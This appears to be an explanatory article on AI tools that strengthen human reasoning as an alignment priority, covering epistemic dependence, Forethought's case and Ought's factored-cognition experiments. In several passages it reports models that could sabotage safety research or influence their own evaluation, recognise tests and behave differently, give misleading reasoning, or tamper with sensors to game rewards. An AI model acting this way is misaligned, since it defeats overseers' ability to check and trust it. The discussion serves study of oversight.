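# AI tools for strengthening human reasoning as an alignment research priority

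## What the strategy is and what it is meant to prevent

AI tools for strengthening human reasoning are programs that help people forecast events, weigh arguments and work out what is true. Researchers often call them epistemic tools. Some funders and researchers think building them is one of the best ways to reduce the danger from advanced AI. They expect people to make high-stakes decisions about AI with the help of AI, and they fear that those people will come to believe whatever the systems tell them. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says it would like a few hundred more people to enter the field, though it warns that nobody yet knows which work will be most useful.

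A decision about releasing a new AI model illustrates the problem. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the US government early access to their most capable models. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Suppose an official has those 30 days to advise on whether the release is safe. The evidence is many thousands of pages of test transcripts, more than the staff can read in time, so they give the transcripts to another AI system, which reports no serious problem. The official has no independent way to tell whether the system is right.

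Parts of this scenario already exist. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in its April 2026 risk report that it used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for its own coding and data generation. It also listed "altering the results of AI safety research" as one way a model could raise the risk of later harm. The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* describes an earlier case in which Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating the same model. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own measurement in this way.

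Much of the disagreement about epistemic tools is over whether building them counts as alignment research, capabilities work or civic technology. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and on checking that they do, for example by testing whether a model behaves the same when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs or plan further ahead, whether or not the people doing it intend that effect. Civic technology is software that helps citizens and institutions inform themselves, deliberate and decide, such as a website that explains bills before a parliament or a platform where residents discuss a city budget.

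### Trusting an expert and depending on AI

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that relying on someone else's judgment is often the only rational course. A layperson who believes something on an expert's word has usually not done the inquiry behind it, and may be unable to do it or even to understand the evidence, but can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Somebody who refused all such help would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig added that people can vouch for experts who vouch for other experts, but someone at the end of the chain must hold the actual evidence.

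Hardwig used "epistemic dependence" for all reliance of this sort. For AI, the term is more useful if it is limited to relying on AI for one's beliefs without being able to tell when it is wrong. An official who accepts a correct summary from an AI system is dependent in this sense only if they would have accepted it just as readily had it been false. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes an extreme form, in which people depend completely on AI for expertise in fields that humans can hardly follow any more.

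Whether someone can tell if an AI adviser deserves trust depends on the checks available. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by those who assess experts, the experts' interests, and their track records. An AI adviser can supply some evidence of each kind, but much of it is weaker than it would be for a human expert.

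A novice can seldom judge an expert's premises, but can notice when one side in a debate answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepted this as a modest sign of expertise. He trusted speed and polish much less, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. Language models have plenty of polish. Marchal and colleagues also cite research in which a model's written reasoning was a plausible story for an answer already fixed. Showing people that reasoning may even make them less careful. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links seeing the reasoning to deference and to a belief that the model is a superior judge.

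Agreement between advisers is harder to assess. An official who doubted one AI system could put the question to four more, and five matching answers would look like a consensus. Goldman used a short calculation to show when such a consensus is worth no more than a single opinion. Call the disputed claim H, and write X(H) when adviser X endorses it. X's endorsement should shift a listener's odds on H by the ratio

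P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H),

which is the chance that X endorses H if H is true, divided by the chance that X endorses it if it is false. If a second adviser, Y, agrees, the listener should multiply by a further ratio:

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H).

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. This happens when Y follows X blindly, because both probabilities are then 1, but it can also happen when Y sometimes dissents.

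An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose X endorses true claims 80 percent of the time and false ones 20 percent of the time. A listener who starts at even odds on H should be 80 percent confident after X endorses it. If a fully independent second adviser of the same quality also endorses H, the listener's confidence should rise to 94 percent, but a copy of X would leave it at 80. If Y agrees with X's endorsement 90 percent of the time when H is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false, Y's agreement should raise confidence to 86 percent. Human experts are not fully independent either, as Goldman stressed, since people in one field usually share influences. But five instances of one AI model are nearly copies, and Marchal and colleagues expect even separate systems to converge if they learn from overlapping data and pursue similar objectives.

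Human experts also have peers and licensing bodies to appraise them. Marchal and colleagues worry that human review of AI systems' work could become obsolete as those systems take over more knowledge production. Public bodies that might appraise AI systems are not in a strong position to do so. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), ABC News' version of a November 2026 Associated Press story, reported that the "tiny" government division that assesses new AI products had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. PBS News' version, *AP sources* (2026), adds that staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the division's independence. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had also not published its framework for reviewing models.

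As for interests, Goldman cited a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that AI could be less swayed by interests than people are, because a program feels no social or economic pressure. That is true of the program, but the company that trains it has sales to protect, and the official's AI adviser may well come from the developer under review or one of its competitors.

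Goldman thought that an adviser's track record might be the best evidence a novice can get. Only a specialist can predict whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there can check when the day comes. An adviser whose predictions keep proving right earns trust from people who don't understand the method. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if outsiders can see its successes, as they can when a mechanic gets a car to start, and "subtle" if it takes an expert to tell good work from bad. Outsiders can sometimes check a subtle field indirectly. For example, they have grounds to trust particle physics because nuclear engineers rely on it and the reactors run. Nguyen calls a subtle field that outsiders can't check even indirectly a cognitive island, with morality and aesthetics as likely examples. People with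 poor judgment in such a field tend to pick bad advisers, who then reinforce their mistakes.

AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and comparisons with data show that a high fraction of its predictions are highly accurate. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it fair to say that people are therefore justified in believing its next prediction. The official deciding on a model's release has no comparable record to rely on. Outsiders may learn whether a model was safe only long after its release, perhaps because it has done harm, and by then the developer will probably have replaced it. Test results are an imperfect substitute, because good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes Anthropic's admission that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model,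 recognised many of its alignment evaluations as tests of some kind.

It is tempting to reply that none of this matters once AI is more accurate than people. Lange gives this reply its due under the name "AI preemptionism": a user who faces a reliably better judge should replace their own reasons with its verdict, since mixing in weaker evidence can only lower accuracy. Lange rejects it, partly because AI output shows so little of the hesitation and inconsistency that betray a human expert's errors. Lange would have users treat the output as one weighty reason among others, and hold back from deferring in four situations:

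- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has relevant evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange's advice to stop deferring in those situations is sensible for someone who can recognise them, but an epistemically dependent person cannot, and so will keep deferring.

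### The tools and the reason for building them early

People who build epistemic tools hope to restore some of these checks or supply better ones. Forecasting tools estimate how likely future events are, so that users can plan around the estimates and later compare them with what happened. Argument-mapping tools turn a dispute into an argument map, a diagram or data structure that shows which claims support or attack others, so that users can find the claim a conclusion depends on. Sensemaking tools combine scattered and disputed information into an account that users can act on.

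The research organisation Forethought makes the full case for building such tools soon, and 80,000 Hours draws on its work. The strategy is a form of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Its supporters aim to have good forecasting and fact-checking in use before the riskiest AI systems arrive, which does not require them to stop anyone else's project.

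Some of this work overlaps with scalable oversight, which is alignment research on methods that let people judge AI output they could not check unaided. An official who used an epistemic tool such as an argument map to find the weak step in an AI-written safety assessment would be practising scalable oversight. Using a forecasting tool to estimate next year's unemployment rate would not count, because the official would not be using it to check an AI's work.

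### The objection in its two forms

One form of the objection is that the work makes AI more capable. Changes that make an AI assistant better at forecasting might also make AI systems better at planning. 80,000 Hours, which recommends the work, raises this concern because it regards AI systems that excel at planning as a threat to human control. It adds that successful projects could attract more money and excitement to AI in general, leaving less time to prepare.

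The other form of the objection is that the work improves public life but leaves AI systems as they are. Better-informed voters and better-run ministries would still have to live with models that might deceive their users. 80,000 Hours itself separates tools that help researchers align AI from tools that improve human decisions more broadly. A critic can accept that distinction and conclude that most epistemic tools are civic technology, which may be well worth having but should not compete with alignment research for people and money.

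### Four questions to ask of any tool

Neither complaint is likely to be true of every tool, so it helps to put the same four questions to each.

To test whether an AI tool improves human judgment, it is useful to compare people who have the tool with similar people who do not, because a system can be impressive on its own and still add nothing to its user's judgment. For forecasts, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Superforecasters, people with a measured record among the most accurate forecasters, provide a demanding human standard.

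*Can the person tell when the tool is wrong, and does the gain outlast its use?* Higher average accuracy does not show that a person can spot the tool's errors. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time can reach 90 percent by copying a tool that is right 90 percent of the time, but will then repeat all its mistakes. Researchers use the term "over-reliance" for accepting AI advice when it is wrong. The gain may also disappear when the tool is unavailable or has failed. Marchal and colleagues fear "cognitive deskilling", in which people who hand over their thinking gradually lose the ability to do it, and experiments have begun to test how far this happens.

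80,000 Hours expects companies to build forecasting tools for financial trading without donor funding, but sees much less commercial pressure to build tools for forecasting other subjects or reasoning about ethics. If a company would have built the same tool a year later, a donor's money makes it available one year sooner, which could still be valuable if important decisions are made during that year.

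How close a tool comes to alignment research depends largely on whether it helps people check AI systems or only use them, which may have less to do with the software than with who adopts it. People could use the same fact-checking program on a politician's speech or on an AI system's account of its own test results.

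## The Forethought argument for building these tools early

Forethought's writers developed their case over about two years. Lukas Finnveden wrote the first long version, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), where "epistemics" means the ways a society finds out what is true and passes it on. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the tools part of a wider programme in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). *AI impacts on epistemics* (April 2026), by Rose Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt, asks whether AI will make the world easier or harder to understand. *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026), by Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, considers what changes once AI systems do most of the work of building the tools.

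Taken together, the four pieces support an argument with four premises:

1. Most of the danger of catastrophe from AI comes from "unforced errors", which are avoidable mistakes by powerful people who do not want the catastrophe.
2. Many of these errors come from false beliefs, so people with better beliefs would make fewer of them.
3. How well a society reasons early in the development of advanced AI affects how well it reasons later, because good and bad conditions both tend to reinforce themselves.
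4. Outsiders can bring useful tools into use sooner than the market would, and so change the order in which protective and dangerous capabilities arrive.

If all four are true, there is a strong case for building the tools now. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that about 30 percent of people working on existential risk (threats of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) should focus on accelerating helpful AI applications today, and think more than half could reasonably do so later. Both figures cover epistemic tools as well as other applications, such as tools for negotiating and verifying treaties and AI that automates safety research.

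### How much of the danger comes from mistakes

Finnveden says that the vast majority of powerful people do not want AI to take control from humans, but he thinks many of them underestimate the risk. He writes that his probability of an AI takeover would "more than halve" if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. Beliefs are well calibrated if, for example, the things a person calls 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. He makes the same argument about human extinction in general.

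The estimate is a personal judgment, not based on a survey or model. It depends on an assumption about how people would act if they saw the danger clearly. Finnveden expects that if a government thought takeover was reasonably likely, it would stop AI companies within its borders from racing each other. He is less sure that countries would stop racing each other, but is fairly optimistic that they would if everyone involved put the probability of takeover at 20 percent or more.

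Building the tools would probably not halve the risk of takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 20 percent and that fully calibrated beliefs would cut it to 10 percent. If better tools moved people a twentieth of the way towards full calibration, and the benefit grew in proportion, the risk would fall to 19.5 percent. Even that half-point reduction would be worth a lot. The benefit may also be far from proportional, because a tool that changed the minds of the few people who decide whether to release a model could matter more than one that informed millions of others.

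The premise is weakest where people understand the danger and go ahead anyway. Finnveden acknowledges one such case, a race whose participants think the difference between winning and losing is comparable to the difference between losing and an AI takeover. Raymond Douglas describes another in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, a post that makes a similar argument and suggests this work may deserve higher priority than technical alignment. Douglas writes that some people would accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI for medical advances that might come in time to save them or their families. A better forecast would not change their minds, because they disagree with others about what is worth risking. Douglas also thinks the typical head of a leading AI company is somewhat worried about causing extinction. He means this as encouragement, but it also suggests that worry alone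 does not stop people from building the systems.

This is partly why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also want coordination tools. Two laboratories might both prefer a slower pace and still race because neither trusts the other to slow down. An AI system that could check compliance without leaking secrets might help them more than a forecast would. Epistemic tools address the part of the danger that comes from ignorance or wishful thinking. The size of that part depends on how governments and companies would behave if they agreed about the risk, which nobody has been able to observe.

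### What AI would have to be better at

More capable AI does not automatically give people better beliefs, so Finnveden contrasts three pairs of abilities and wants AI to improve faster at one ability in each pair than at the other.

The contrast closest to everyday use is between persuading people of true things and persuading them of anything. An AI system that argues equally well for true and false claims gives its users no reason to move towards the truth. Finnveden cites a test in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a Google DeepMind paper, in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at convincing people of truths than of falsehoods. He wondered whether this was only because the developers had trained the models to be honest. Rohin Shah, a researcher at the company, told him that, as far as Shah knew, the team had had no trouble getting the model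 to lie. The result is encouraging, but it came from models now more than two years old. Finnveden also notes a standing pressure in the other direction, because it is easier to measure whether an AI system has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true.

He also wants AI to become better at work that helps people understand the world, such as forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, relative to work that builds new technology, such as coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. He gives four reasons why progress in one might not carry over to the other. Builders usually find out sooner whether something works, and can more often describe their problem in precise mathematics. Their problems also tend to be more specialised, whereas a strategist has to combine untidy evidence from many fields. Finally, politics is less likely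 to bias builders' conclusions. Finnveden suspects, but is not confident, that faster progress in understanding would make people safer, because they would be better prepared for accidents and misuse.

The last contrast is between knowledge that developers can use for their own goals and knowledge that only the AI system can use. Finnveden's example is an AI trained to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developer would see only projected prices. If the system also had goals of its own, it could pursue them using abilities its developer did not know about. Even a harmless system would be less useful than it could be, because people could apply its full abilities only to goals that are easy to measure, such as predicting prices correctly, and not to harder ones, such as judging well whether a new technology is safe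 to release.

Scalable oversight could help with all three. If people can break an AI's argument into parts and spot-check some of them, it becomes practical to distrust claims that come without an argument they can check. They can also draw out more of what the system knows, which helps most in fields where it takes a long time to find out who was right. Finnveden notes that this part of the programme overlaps heavily with alignment research.

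### Two filters for projects

Many improvements to AI tools become worthless within a couple of years. Finnveden uses two filters to avoid work of this kind.

A project should stay useful as computing power grows. Methods that make good use of more computation tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge, which AI researchers call the "bitter lesson." A forecasting program that takes a model through a fixed series of steps may help today, but Finnveden expects future systems to choose their own steps.

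The work should also be something companies lack a strong incentive to do themselves. For example, Finnveden would not try to build better general-purpose agents, because AI companies already put huge effort into this and will do it better.

One of Finnveden's favoured projects is to have AI write and resolve forecasting questions automatically. One system would write questions about what the next day's newspaper will report, a second would estimate the probabilities, and a third would read the newspaper and record the answers. Developers could then train forecasting models on the results. The project easily passes the test of computing power, since more computation produces more questions and better models write clearer ones. In 2024 his main worry was that models were not yet quite good enough to make the project easy.

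The test of incentives is harder to pass now than in 2024, when Finnveden thought the project met it. In April 2026, he and Cotton-Barratt wrote in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that there is probably already an appetite for investing in forecasting. The case for donor funding is therefore stronger if the questions cover subjects on which few people trade, such as the effects of a proposed safety rule.

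Finnveden sees some value even in tools that will not last. A striking demonstration might lead governments and AI companies to prepare earlier, though he is only somewhat convinced of this, because officials may base their expectations of AI on a general impression of how clever the latest model is. A forecasting system that starts now will also have a longer track record when people need to decide whether to trust it.

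### Why the timing might matter

Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt think that waiting until AI can build the tools cheaply would do a lot of harm, because people with good information and methods can recognise further improvements that people with bad ones often miss. Their historical examples are the Scientific Revolution, in which good methods led to better ones, and cults that cut members off from friends and relatives who might raise doubts. Nguyen makes a similar point about subtle fields, in which people with poor judgment choose advisers who make their judgment worse.

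AI adds its own feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Early products also shape what users expect, and therefore what companies can sell. Finnveden also argues for introducing good methods before anyone knows what they will show, because people who believe they are right will expect a better method to support them and may welcome it. They are more likely to oppose it once they learn that it contradicts them.

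It has always taken effort to keep improving or corrupting a society's reasoning, and people adapt to new kinds of deception. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt argue that AI weakens both of these limits on change, because automated labour can supply the effort and people may adapt too slowly. They acknowledge that this may make a collapse more likely than a steady improvement.

Their examples show that such loops exist, but not that a modest outside push could decide which way a whole society goes. Finnveden calls this part of the case less solid than the claim that good reasoning matters. He also expects that companies that neglect forecasting and strategic analysis now could turn to them once their systems are capable enough. If so, neglect would cause a delay, which would do harm mainly if people made serious mistakes in the meantime.

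Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make a similar argument about the order in which capabilities arrive. They doubt that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades, because the market will supply most valuable ones soon after they become possible. The possible gain may be only weeks or months for products that companies are eager to sell, but many months or even years for tools that are harder to imagine or less profitable. Their methods include:

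- collecting specialised data, such as records of identified mistakes in decision-making;
- creating benchmarks that give developers a target;
- writing scaffolds, which are programs around an AI model that give it tools, steps and instructions for a task;
- persuading companies and governments to devote computing power to the tools;
- removing obstacles to adoption, such as a poor interface or a lack of trust.

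A small group can do most of this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous capability often requires agreement among rivals.

Speeding up a tool by a few months can determine whether it arrives before the problem it addresses. Suppose AI systems will be able to run convincing mass persuasion campaigns in June 2028, and a reliable tool for tracing claims to their sources will appear that September. A project that speeds the tool up by four months would put it in users' hands a month before the campaigns begin. If the tool would otherwise have arrived in 2027 or 2030, the four months would not change the order. In *Project ideas*, an earlier list of possible work, Finnveden says it is unclear whether AI will be able to help with such problems before it causes them. This uncertainty is a reason to try to speed the tools up, but it also means that nobody can know in advance which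 projects will change the order.

### Fields in which training gets little feedback

The computer scientist Wei Dai replied to Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt that AI was already moving in the wrong direction. Developers make models much better at mathematics and coding by having them attempt many problems, checking the answers with a program, and reinforcing whatever produced correct ones. No such program can check a theory of ethics or a 20-year strategy. Dai therefore expects philosophy, long-range strategy and even the softer sciences to fall behind. Skill at manipulation may keep up, because a system gets quick feedback on whether a user liked or accepted its answer. Dai reports that he cannot trust an AI to judge whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field are reasonable, and he thinks progress on this has been almost imperceptible.

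If Dai is right, ordinary training will be slowest to improve the abilities that Finnveden wants to grow faster. Extra work on them is then more valuable, because companies are less likely to develop them, but also harder, because it lacks the feedback that drives progress elsewhere.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work closer to what Dai has in mind. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), so Epoch instead judged the models by the standards it applies to its employees. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

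Epoch published results for six newer models in November, including the two at the top of its index of benchmark results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six met the employee standard.

These results give Dai some support. Models that lead on benchmarks still fell short of the standard for ordinary staff work, which suggests that success on easily graded tasks does not reliably predict success on other tasks. A model that meets about two-thirds of the grading criteria could still help a user who can spot what is missing, but an epistemically dependent user would miss those gaps. However, the tasks covered graphics as well as research, so the overall results do not show how much of the shortfall was in judgment.

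Forecasting offers a different kind of test of Dai's argument. By 2026, AI systems had become serious competitors to skilled human forecasters, and they had improved at predicting politics and economics even though these fields are not mathematics. Forecasting questions eventually have answers, so developers can score the models and train them on the results. This suggests that progress depends less on the subject than on whether someone can find out soon enough who was right.

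Long-range forecasts remain a problem, because a developer cannot wait ten years for a training signal. Finnveden proposes that researchers have AI systems reason in different ways about events one to twelve months ahead, see which ways give the best forecasts, and apply the lessons to longer periods. He wants lessons that people can understand, such as a finding that arguments from analogy tend to mislead. A very long prompt that works for unknown reasons would be less useful, since nobody could judge whether it would still work for events decades away.

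Finnveden would also run an adversarial version of the experiment, in which a team makes the AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible and checks whether the people they advise notice. This would directly test for epistemic dependence. If people accept terrible forecasts, he argues, everyone should assume that a deceptive AI could also mislead them about the longer term. He thinks the experiment is urgent because researchers may later be able to test AI models on past events, using models that have seen only older data, but they cannot do the same with people.

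Philosophy has no comparable way to test answers. Dai describes a philosophical problem as a tree of arguments, counterarguments and replies that grows exponentially as people extend it. Nobody knows how much of the tree is enough to settle a question, and philosophers who have read the same literature still disagree. AI could extend the tree quickly, but it might pursue the wrong branches or produce more than anyone could read in the time available. Many people would then be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusion, although neither forecasting scores nor Epoch's tasks show that it would draw the right one.

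### The comparison with the internet

A commenter on Douglas's post gave a historical reason for doubt. Someone in 1980 who heard about both the internet and the AI models of 2025 would probably have expected the internet to do more for coordination and sensible decisions, but it was not great at either. The commenter suspected that AI would likewise make things both better and worse, and that people who tried to steer it would have about as much influence as internet activists had.

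Douglas agreed that current models would by default make things both better and worse, but gave three reasons why AI might be easier to steer:

- people may be more motivated, because the problems that require coordination are pressing and obvious, and the heads of AI companies worry more about disaster than the heads of social media companies do;
- a small number of companies control the most powerful AI;
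- much of the benefit could come from informing a few powerful decision-makers, which is easier than improving everyone's reasoning.

The last of these is the most convincing, since a tool for a few hundred officials does not have to win over a mass audience. Concentrated control is a more doubtful advantage. It means reformers have fewer companies to persuade, but Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt point out that it could also let someone influence many people's beliefs at once by altering the AI systems they all use.

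Another commenter, who had been online since the early 1990s, remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative. They dated the change to some time after Facebook launched, when companies began to optimise for engagement and learned that anger produced it. On this account, the internet helped people reason together until companies found a more profitable use for it. AI companies also have reasons to please their users, so epistemic tools could go the same way, depending on who builds them and how those builders earn money.

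### When the tools become cheap to build

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden argue that the main obstacle to these tools is already changing. In about 2024, it was the quality of the underlying models. By April 2026, they thought existing models could support many useful tools that nobody had put enough effort into building. They expect that as AI takes over software development and research, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The hard part will then be making sure that the tools lead people to the truth and that people trust the right ones.

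They call a failure of the first kind epistemic misalignment, in which a powerful tool steers people away from the truth and nobody notices. Suppose developers train a tool to clarify difficult concepts and reward it whenever users say that it helped. The tool may become very good at making users feel that they understand, whether or not they do. Developers could use a second AI to judge the answers, but they would need a way to check that its errors were not making the problem worse.

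Forethought also worries about trust lock-in. A mediocre tool that arrives early may win users, recommend itself over its rivals, and become hard to replace. Someone with a political agenda could exploit this by presenting a biased tool as neutral.

The difficulties vary with the task. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden are less worried about hidden errors in forecasting, because forecasters can build up a public record. For tools that track misinformation, they worry mainly about trust lock-in, because a program that millions of people rely on to settle disputes would have enormous influence. They worry most about conceptual research, since people are poor judges of whether a new idea is illuminating or merely satisfying. They fear that people may adopt tools for it before anyone has a good way to check them.

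A donor who pays programmers to build an epistemic tool today may be buying something that AI could produce for much less in a few years. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden see reasons to build some early versions anyway, because the tools may be needed before they become cheap and because early products influence later ones. They also recommend getting tools into use early where adoption is the main obstacle. This could entrench a bad tool, but they reply that some tool will have the first-mover advantage regardless, and that people who worry about the danger should not leave that position to others. The reply works only if those people can tell that their own tool is reliable, which is easier in forecasting than in philosophy.

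The case for funding work now is stronger when more computing power cannot speed that work up. Researchers can record experts' discussions as they reach decisions, or collect human judgments of what a wise decision looks like. AI companies can train models on data that stops at a fixed date, so that forecasters can test their methods on questions whose answers the models have not seen. Finnveden notes that a company has to plan for this before an expensive training run begins, and that keeping later information out is surprisingly hard because websites often update old articles.

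Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden also want outsiders to be able to inspect how epistemic tools work and measure how they behave. Few organisations have both large computing budgets and incentives to serve the public, so they suggest that smaller organisations with good incentives focus on publicly evaluating the tools that richer companies build. Evaluating a tool costs less than building a competing one, and users will need evaluations more as convincing tools become easier to make.

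## From Ought to AI debate: tools for judging answers one cannot check

Several years before Forethought published its case, a small American nonprofit called Ought was building epistemic tools, which it regarded as alignment research. Ought wanted people to be able to trust an AI system's answer to a hard question by checking the steps that led to it, even if they could not check the answer itself.

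### Splitting a question into parts

Ought's central idea was factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, part of a tutorial for programmers, defines this as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. People or AI models can then do each task.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) uses the example of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would do them good or harm. A chatbot would answer with a few paragraphs of advice, which the person could only accept or ignore. A factored version goes roughly like this:

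1. Pin down the question, including the type of supplement, the benefit the person hopes for and what would persuade them to take it.
2. Search for papers that might answer it.
3. Ask of each paper whether it addresses the question, whether its participants resembled the person, whether it reports a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and whether its risk of bias is acceptably low.
4. Discard every paper that fails one of these tests.
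5. Summarise what the remaining papers found or, if none remain, loosen the question and search again.

Most of the work is in the third step, and it takes very little context. Someone who knows nothing about iron can find out whether a trial assigned its participants at random. If the search finds 40 papers, there are 160 small questions, and 160 separate calls to an AI model could answer them at the same time. If the final advice looks odd, the person can look back through the answers and find, for instance, that it rests on a single trial in people with severe anaemia.

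The method depends on splitting the problem into the right parts. If the plan includes no question about side effects, it will miss them, however carefully someone answers the other questions. Some judgments are hard to split, as Ought found when it tried the method on people.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims, each with short supporting quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold without seeing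 the review. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its case passed.

The analysis covered 49 claims, of which 24 were true. Judges who saw a claim with no supporting case did no better than chance. When judges evaluated the full cases, Ought combined their judgments and accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69 percent of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51 percent of the time. However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judgments after seeing the answers, and two other rules it reported were right 59 and 55 percent of the time.

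The method was much better at stopping false claims than at recognising true ones, partly because judges had to accept every step of an argument for it to pass. If judges recognise a sound step 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, an argument with four sound steps will pass only 41 percent of the time. Ought hoped to extend the method to much longer arguments, which many more judges would have to accept.

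Judges also overlooked gaps between steps. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The supporting subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could not point this out because rebuttals could contain only quotations from the review.

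### Supervising steps instead of results

Ought applied the same thinking to the training of AI. Developers often train a system by rewarding good results, which Ought called supervising outcomes. Ought preferred supervising process, in which people judge whether each step is sensible. For example, a company that wants an AI adviser on business decisions could reward the adviser for decisions that later made money, or train it to recommend decisions that a human supervisor approves in advance, after examining the reasons with the help of other AI tools.

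Ought gave two reasons for preferring the second method. First, long-range work such as AI policy lacks timely results to train on, a problem that Dai and Finnveden also raised. Second, a system trained on measured results has an incentive to improve the measurements by any means available, such as compromising the sensors. A system rewarded for sound steps has less to gain from doing this. It could still learn to produce steps that only look sound, and the judges in Ought's own experiment often disagreed about which steps those were.

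Ought expected strong competition from the other approach. It acknowledged that developers can almost always improve a system on a given measure by optimising the whole system for it, but that people can then no longer make sense of the separate parts. Ought's preferred method did not win in mathematics and coding, at least, where developers train models on correct final answers.

Ought showed that visible steps could make an AI system more accurate. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) started with simple programs that split a task into parts, and compared the results with known answers. When an answer was wrong, they used a record of the run to find the step that had failed, then improved that step or split it further. For example, if a program misidentified the placebo in a clinical trial, they could see whether it had picked the wrong passage or misread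 the right one. Accuracy on papers held back for testing rose from 25 to 65 percent for identifying placebos, from 53 to 70 percent for judging how well participants had followed a treatment, and from 38 to 69 percent for answering questions about research papers on language processing.

These are large gains, but the developers always had the correct answers to compare with. An official reading an AI-written safety assessment has no answer key, and would have to find the faulty step without first knowing that the conclusion was wrong.

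### Elicit becomes a company

The programs in those tests were part of Elicit, a research assistant that Ought had built to find and summarise scientific papers. In a post on its theory of change, Ought said that designing Elicit around supervising process would support better reasoning in the short run and alignment in the long run. In a question-and-answer session, Ought said it was pursuing its research through a product because the method relied on steps that people endorse, so it needed users who cared about good reasoning and had hard problems to solve.

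In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ought sold its intellectual property to the company, transferred most of its staff and kept a stake in the business. Ought's independent directors said the change would let Elicit raise money and grow. One of those directors, Owen Cotton-Barratt, later co-wrote three of the four Forethought pieces.

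Elicit raised $9 million in its first funding round, led by the venture fund Fifty Years, and said more than 200,000 researchers used its product each month. It kept Ought's mission of using machine learning to scale up good reasoning. The funding announcement mentioned alignment only once, as a field some of the investors had expertise in. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, though it said it might resume its work if Elicit made enough money for its investors.

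Independent tests suggest that Elicit is useful but can miss many relevant studies. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, used it to repeat the searches for four published reviews of medical and public health research. Elicit found an average of 39.5 percent of the relevant studies, compared with 94.5 percent for the original searches. It also found 11 relevant studies that the original reviewers had missed. About 42 percent of the studies Elicit selected were relevant, compared with fewer than 8 percent of those the original searches returned, but this comparison overstates Elicit's advantage because it counts Elicit's results after screening and the reviewers' results before screening.

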